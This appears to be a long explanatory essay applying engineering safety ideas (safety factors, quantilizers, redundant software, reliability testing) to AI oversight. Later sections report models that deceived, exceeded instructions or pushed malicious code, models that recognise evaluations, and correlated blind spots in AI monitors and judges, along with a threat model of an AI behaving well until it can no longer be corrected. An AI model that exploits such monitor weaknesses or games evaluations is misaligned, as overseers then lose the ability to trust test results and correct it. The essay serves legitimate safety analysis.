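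Suppose engineers list ten ways a dam could fail, each with a probability of one in a million per year, for a total of about 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that they have missed something serious, which would give the dam a 1 percent chance of failing each year. That possibility adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk, ten times the total for everything on the list. Refining the ten estimates would hardly change the overall risk, but a thicker wall might reduce the risk from whatever they missed.

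Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups. One group, "safety reserves", includes safety factors. Another, inherently safe design, removes a hazard, as the password hash does, instead of guarding against it. Möller and Hansson think these methods make more sense when we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Engineers add a reserve partly to allow for mistakes in their calculations. *Safe Design* draws a similar lesson from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

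This is a good defence of safety factors, but it leaves open how large they should be. Engineers mostly set them from experience with similar structures. That experience includes failures nobody understood at the time, which is why the factor can cover causes that aren't on any list. Experience is a poorer guide for new kinds of structure.

### The bridge at Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. By the usual account, its designers had made it strong enough to withstand a steady 120-mile-an-hour wind. On November 7 it broke up in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. The force of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so the bridge faced about an eighth of the steady force it was built to withstand.

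The deck was unusually narrow and flexible, and it began to twist. Its twisting changed the flow of air around it, so that the wind kept pushing it in the direction it was already moving. In simplified form, the angle of twist θ obeys

Iθ″ + (d − a)θ′ + kθ = 0,

where θ′ is the speed of the twisting and θ″ its acceleration. I is the deck's resistance to changes in its motion, k is its stiffness, d is the friction that damps the motion, and a is the push that the wind adds, which grows with the wind's speed. Once a is larger than d, even a tiny twist grows. A calculation for a steady load leaves out the deck's motion entirely, so the designers could have doubled their margin for the wind's push without learning anything about this danger.

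The Tacoma Narrows collapse was not an unknown unknown. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854, but designers had come to think that only smaller and lighter bridges were at risk. The new bridge also bounced visibly from the start. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested models of it and proposed cutting holes in its solid side girders or covering them with curved panels. He finished this stress-testing only days before the collapse, too late for the bridge to be modified. A much stiffer deck would probably have survived too, but the designers saw no reason to add a margin of stiffness when their theory implied that they could safely reduce it.

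### A margin on how hard an agent searches

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a comparable margin for AI in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected usefulness and keeps only the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

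In this invented example, q is 1 percent:

| Plan | Trusted probability | Estimated value | Maximizer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 70% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Pick stocks carefully | 25% | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Make a clever, honest trade | 4.9999% | 12 | 0% | 99.99% |
| Crash the market and profit from it | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% |

The maximizer always crashes the market, while the quantilizer nearly always makes the clever trade, which earns about twice as much as the average trusted plan.

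It is easy to prove a limit on the harm. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Adding up over all actions,

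Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution causes harm once in a million choices and q is 1 percent, the quantilizer causes harm at most once in 10,000. The example reaches this limit because the harmful plan scores highest.

The proof doesn't depend on what c measures, so it covers harms that nobody has imagined. It would hold even if an enemy chose c after studying the quantilizer. The quantilizer also needs no accurate model of the world, unlike the pessimistic agent, which had a guarantee only if the true world was among its models. The quantilizer's guarantee depends instead on the trusted distribution.

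Taylor also proved that no other method can combine the same limit on harm with a higher estimated value. Ryan Carey sets out the argument in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). If a method makes one action 1,000 times as likely as the trusted distribution does, that action might account for all the hidden harm, and the expected harm could then be 1,000 times as high. Ruling this out requires a limit on that ratio for every action.

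A KL penalty limits an average instead, so it offers weaker protection. Suppose a disaster has a trusted probability of one in a billion. An agent that causes it 10 percent of the time and otherwise behaves normally has a KL divergence of only about 1.7, even though it makes the disaster 100 million times as likely. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent can have a larger divergence, up to 2.3, but it can make the disaster at most ten times as likely.

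### Six choices in a row

The limit applies to each choice separately, and most agents make many choices. If q is 10 percent, each choice can multiply the probability of harm by up to 10, so six successive choices can multiply it by up to a million. A harm that had a probability of one in a million could therefore become certain without any choice violating the bound.

This doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. Suppose the harm follows from six particular decisions, each of which a trusted person makes one time in ten. The person would make all six only once in a million attempts. If those decisions score highest at every step, the quantilizer makes all six every time, although none looks unusual on its own.

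In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy responds by applying the limit to the agent's whole policy. With a single 10 percent selection among complete six-step plans, the probability of harm rises to at most 1 in 100,000. Kosoy also gives an efficient algorithm for finding such a policy. However, the agent gets only one selection's worth of improvement over all six steps, and the longer it runs, the less improvement it can make per step.

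### What the margin costs

A simple way to build a quantilizer is to have a model that imitates people produce many plans, and keep the best. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that this is inefficient. Selecting the best of a million plans takes a million samples but provides only 20 bits of optimization, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A developer would probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. One commenter replied that the developer could do the sampling just once and train a second model on the selected plans.

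Developers often use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the original model. With N at 100, this is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q at 1 percent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward theoretically possible for a given KL divergence from the original model. If so, nearly all of the lost performance comes from staying close to the original model, and little comes from the selection method.

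A more serious problem is that the trusted distribution may itself contain harm. Jermyn worries that a model trained on human text could imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. If one plan in 1,000 comes from such an imitation and these plans score highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 percent will choose only those plans. A larger q makes this less likely but also gives up the extra ability that made selection worthwhile. The bound still holds, but it gives no reassurance when the starting probability of harm is that high.

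The trusted distribution also has to contain the right precautions. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey points out that the method could make rare, unmeasured benefits even rarer. For example, if people stop one time in 20 to check for a danger their instructions don't mention, and checking lowers their score, the quantilizer may never check.

Competition pushes companies to lower q. Suppose a company lowers q from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which raises the maximum chance of harm per choice from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its system gets better results, and a trial of 100 choices still has at least a 90 percent chance of going without an accident. The company, or a rival, may then lower q again. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls quantilization risky for this reason, because performance seems to improve until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.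 It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build the same limit into its successors. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if the trusted distribution treats doing so as bizarre. But people build maximizers quite often, so a distribution based on people may not treat it that way.

None of these replies gives a company a reason to keep a margin that its competitors drop. Such a reason would have to come from an outside rule or from evidence that the margin pays for itself.

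### Tests and successors

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line, but earned reward for being further to the right. A reward maximizer parked the car on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

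The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human attempts and did better than the maximizer in all three games. But plain imitation of all the attempts did somewhat better still in two of them, and a quantilizer clearly beat it only in the hopping game, with q at 1 percent. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help. Carey had only 380 pinball attempts, and the top tenth is 38 games, which isn't much to learn from.

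In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) earlier proved a related result for an agent that can safely explore every state of its world. If the agent then settles in a randomly chosen high-reward state instead of the one with the highest reward, it does nearly as well as possible, as long as the reward is false in only a tiny share of states.

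The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as mainly a theoretical tool. The closest method in common use is best-of-N sampling, and researchers have been looking for ways to stop it from selecting bad answers that fool the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for tuning how strongly to select. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual answers. For example, an answer with a score of 9 and a penalty of 5 would lose to an ordinary one with a score of 7 and a penalty of 1.

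The closest successor to Taylor's idea is *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), which also limits how much more likely a new policy can make any action than a safe policy does. Developers don't have to guess the limit, because the method calculates it from records of the safe policy's behaviour and the level of risk the user will accept. The researchers tested their methods on tasks that included medical questions and the design of biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate limits improved performance because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. A company doing this work would therefore have a reason besides safety to keep the margin.

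But the calculation needs records of the harm in question. A thousand records without an accident can't show that the accident rate is below one in a million, and records of false medical claims can't be used to estimate a harm that nobody measured. The limit on each action's probability still restrains unmeasured harms, as in Taylor's proof, but the developers will have chosen its size based on a different harm.

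### Accidents and searches

Margins of strength work against accidents partly because accidental loads aren't aimed at the weakest point. Suppose a floor has 100 panels. Each can hold 300 kilograms and normally carries 100, so the safety factor is 3. People moving around at random will rarely put three times the usual weight on one panel, but someone who wants to break the floor only has to put slightly more than 3 percent of the total load there. SIKE's longer keys were a margin of this sort, and they failed once somebody found a different kind of attack.

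A quantilizer's margin limits the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. For instance, a coding agent at an electricity company would need considerable skill just to get a harmful change accepted. The paper also proves that the right limit on capability prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

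Developers still have to find that limit, and they can't do so just by measuring how far a system has moved from its original behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that this distance can't be used to rank systems by their vulnerability to reward hacking. One system may find an exploit very close to its original behaviour, while another moves much further without finding any.

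A safety margin sized for accidents therefore fails against a system that is free to search for ways past it. Limiting the search can protect even against harms nobody foresaw, if the trusted distribution is safe enough and the limit covers everything the system does. The second condition is demanding. Suppose trusted people have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm with each choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, they have about a 1 percent chance of causing it at least once. For a quantilizer that applies a q of 1 percent to each choice separately, the chance could be as high as 63 percent.

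## Redundancy and the experiment with 27 programs

A safety margin makes one safeguard stronger. Redundancy adds more safeguards, in the hope that at least one of them will hold. Suppose a company puts three checks between an AI system and a harmful action, and each check misses 1 percent of harmful actions. If the checks fail independently, so that knowing one has failed doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all three miss is

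0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The company doesn't need to know why any of the checks fail, so this protection would extend to causes that nobody foresaw.

The multiplication is wrong if the checks can fail together. A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. If such a cause is present in one harmful action out of 1,000, all three checks will miss at least one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated rate. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness won't bring the rate below one in 1,000.

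### One specification, 27 programs

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed using redundancy to protect against programming errors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, working separately, and the computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers had used pairs of programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and to run railway signals in Sweden, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. One enthusiast suggested that buyers could get by with mail-order software from hobbyists.

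Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

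Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times in a million, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
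|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where independence would predict fewer than one. The total of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

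About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. One condition required the program to recognize when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, since they had cleared up its ambiguities after an earlier experiment.

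### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis dismissed the students' work as a "casual programming process", and his side said that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had used students too, and that their own programs failed less often than any whose failure rates the critics had published. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. More testing might not have helped much. Shimeall and Leveson later found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same things as programmers.

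The critics also complained that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification left less room for diversity because it told the programmers which algorithms to use. The critics had also reported that identical faults were rare in their programs, but that doesn't test independence, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

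Their best answer was a replication by a group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs written by a method much like the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The objection about scale still has some force, because none of these experiments used professional programmers on a large system. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. They warned against trusting N-version programming with lives based on a calculation that assumed independent failures, but they didn't claim the method was useless.

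### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Two separately written programs both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

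chance of joint failure = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and is zero only if they are all equally hard.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and make each program fail half the time, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 1 in 400, which is 100 times higher. Once the first program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second program has a 50 percent chance of failing too.

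This is a problem for anyone who hopes redundancy will cover unknown unknowns. A situation nobody thought of is likely to be hard for every team, since none will have prepared for it.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated what voting could achieve in an invented population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the cut would have been more than 100,000-fold. Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs get a certain input wrong, a vote among three programs chosen at random fails on it 65 percent of the time, and a vote among a very large number nearly always fails.

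One remedy is to make the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages, so that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this. In the example above, suppose one method always fails on half of the hard inputs and the other always fails on the other half. Each still fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, but they never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed this work in *Modelling software design diversity* and saw no way for engineers to justify assuming this about a real system. They concluded that engineers have to measure how often programs fail together.

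### Seven hiding places

The same reasoning explains why hiding seven password keys in seven places, the design Yudkowsky criticized in his MIRI dialogue, adds little security. Here the intruders vary rather than the inputs. Suppose one intruder in 100 can read the disk directly and so gets every key, and each of the others has a separate 10 percent chance of finding each key. With one key, about 11 percent of intruders succeed. A second key reduces this to 2 percent, but five more only reduce it to 1 percent, because the intruder who reads the disk always gets in. Each hiding place also needs its own code, and a fault in any of that code might let someone read the disk.

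Yudkowsky gives a similar example about encryption, in which an amateur invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that they can't all be breakable. An intern at the NSA breaks them all in an afternoon. Yudkowsky still accepts extra defences behind a sound first one, such as the password hash, as long as they don't make the system much harder to understand. When Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with an older method, the redundancy worked because the older method was strong enough by itself.

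Like safety margins, even fully independent checks offer much less protection against a system that is searching for a way past them.

### AI models that check one another

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much bigger. Agents from different companies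 made this mistake, in different programming languages.

Companies also use AI models to grade and monitor other models, and those models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a tempting wrong answer is a common cause of error, and common causes defeat redundancy. A judge that shares another model's mistake marks it as correct, so the AI judges in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

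Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. If the trend continues, then as models improve, people will rely more on AI overseers that increasingly share the same blind spots. Both results are correlations, mostly from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues don't know what causes the trend.

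Newer results put a number on how little a bigger panel adds. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models had a ρ of 0.391, which makes them worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one of three sets of questions and clearly better on the other two. By contrast, the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping data, were worth only about 2.6 votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

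### What partial redundancy is worth

Knight and Leveson also calculated how well their students' programs would have done in groups of three, deciding by majority vote. The last row of this table is calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | About 700 |
| Average group of three | About 40 |
| Average group of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

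On average, the vote was about 40 times worse than independence would predict but still about 17 times better than one program, though some single programs beat some groups of three. The AI-written programs benefited less. Voting in threes cut their average from 387 failures to 131, mainly by protecting against the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

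Redundancy also has drawbacks besides the need for extra programs. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which separate programs can't fix. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that check code. However many models are on the panel, they all check the code against the same specification, and if it contains a loophole, they may all approve an exploit.

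Checking the questions on which models disagree can catch more mistakes than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. If a lawyer had checked every question on which the models disagreed, as the Swedish signals turned red when their programs disagreed, a shared mistake could have gone unnoticed on at most 1.6 percent of questions. The lawyer would have had a lot to check, because one model's mistake is enough to cause a disagreement.

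### Measuring diversity

It isn't enough to count how many companies the models come from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that this can overstate how diverse a group is, and recommends measuring how the models behave and checking the result against their actual joint failures. Goel and colleagues' measure is one way to do this. In its simplest form, it is

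(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 81 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 87 percent, the measure is 5.7/18.7, or about 0.3. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1.

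Such measurements are least informative for the systems whose safety most depends on them. US aviation rules in effect allow a critical system on an airliner one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently at that level. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out a further difficulty with AI judges. A panel's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how it will do against a model trained to win its approval, because the training can steer the model towards whatever mistakes the judges share.

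## Testing frontier models before release

AI companies rely on stress-testing more than on any other safeguard. Before releasing a model, they give it many thousands of tasks, look for failures such as deception or dangerous advice, and then retrain, restrict or withhold the model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four kinds of check at OpenAI: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training, monitoring while staff use the model, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI has to judge from the results how the model will behave in billions of untested uses.

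### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would still have a 5 percent chance of happening, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

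After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would bring 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300,000. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the company would need three billion tests without a failure.

The rule's one great advantage is that nobody has to imagine the failure beforehand. A random sample of real uses contains every kind of failure in its true proportion, so the limit applies to all of them together, including unknown unknowns. But the testers have to recognize a failure when they see one. If they check only for poison gas recipes, they will pass a model that quietly sabotages code.

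Aircraft engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years to see one fail.

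Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one set of data that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug, and on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The expected testing time is much shorter for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. It would be about 16 months if the system took one input a day and each test lasted a tenth of a second.

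Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a system is and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer has no prior reason to trust a system, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure gives even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. An observer with good prior reason to trust the system would need fewer hours, but most of their confidence would then come from that reason and not from the tests.

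They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. This problem is worse for language models, since retraining a model to correct one behaviour can alter others. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that *IEC 61508*, a widely used safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

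### Forecasting from the worst cases

Counting only passes and failures leaves out how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer. A model may refuse two prompts in a test, though it would give a dangerous answer to one of them once in 100 tries and to the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated this probability for each prompt and used the highest values to forecast how a model would behave across far more prompts.

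A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers could work out the chance of one particular dangerous sentence without waiting for the model to write it, which would be hopeless for a one-in-a-trillion answer. They did this for ten chemicals and nine biological substances, using prompts that another model had written to extract instructions.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n,

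−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test. In other words, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one gets a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
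| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures, but if users sent 100,000 prompts, at least one of them would probably be a prompt that makes the model fail a tenth of the time.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the settings they tried, the figure was 72 percent. Some misses were large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and these occurred 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst.

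They also tried the method on a model that answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The 100,000 prompts described the job the model was supposed to do, such as assisting in sales or medicine. On average, the forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points.

This improves on 3/n, but the researchers extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. A company with 1,000 test prompts and a billion expected uses would need to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones didn't change their prompts after seeing what worked. The researchers also had to specify each bad behaviour before they could calculate its probability, so the method can't warn of an unknown unknown.

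### Two barrels

Both methods assume that the tests and the real uses come from the same source. Defenders of the worst-case argument think this assumption fails when it matters most. Suppose an AI is still weak enough for its makers to correct, and it passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from its uses. By the 3/n rule, it probably fails in no more than 0.03 percent of those uses. But the tests give no statistical guarantee about the same AI after large capability gains, when it could fail in nearly all of them.

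The draws from A are still evidence about B if the two are alike. Physicists have measured the electron's mass only in the past, but they expect it to stay the same. Defenders therefore need a particular reason to expect a difference, and they offer at least two. One is their third premise, that capability gains open new loopholes. The other is that an AI may realize that its makers will correct it if it shows what it wants, and so behave well until they no longer can. If a well-behaved weak AI became a badly behaved strong one, people who find these reasons convincing would rate their surprise at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

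A record of safe releases doesn't guarantee that the next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the uses are independent and equally likely to succeed, and nobody knew that likelihood in advance, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even that figure depends on the eleventh model being as likely to be safe as the first ten were.

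An obvious reply is to test each new model too, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the new model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

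Whatever results had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra didn't carry over to a successor due only weeks later. The barrel argument predicts this kind of surprise. But OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model, and could then decide not to release it. The failures were also known risks. Researchers had worried about deception for years, so the company had tests for it.

Tests have also shown improvement from one model to the next. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this later model matched or beat its other recent models on most measures of alignment. If the improvement is real, developers have reduced a problem without designing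 a model that could withstand every exploit.

Doing better than an earlier model doesn't make a model safe to release. In aviation, regulators set the acceptable failure rate in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic published with the model. He complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but he tentatively agrees with its conclusion that the risk from misalignment is low.

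### Models that recognize a test

A model that does better in tests may not behave better outside them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 did better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Recent models show a lot of evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of the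 transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72 percent) but mentioned being tested more often (11 percent).

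For the 3/n rule, the important question is how many tests still resemble real use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, and its developers discard every test in which awareness might explain the good behaviour. The middle rows of this table borrow the two percentages for Mythos 5.2, although they come from different sets of tests:

| Tests discarded | Tests left | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
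|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 43% | 5,700 | 0.053% | About 530,000 |
| 96% | 400 | 0.75% | 7.5 million |
| All | 0 | No limit | Any number |

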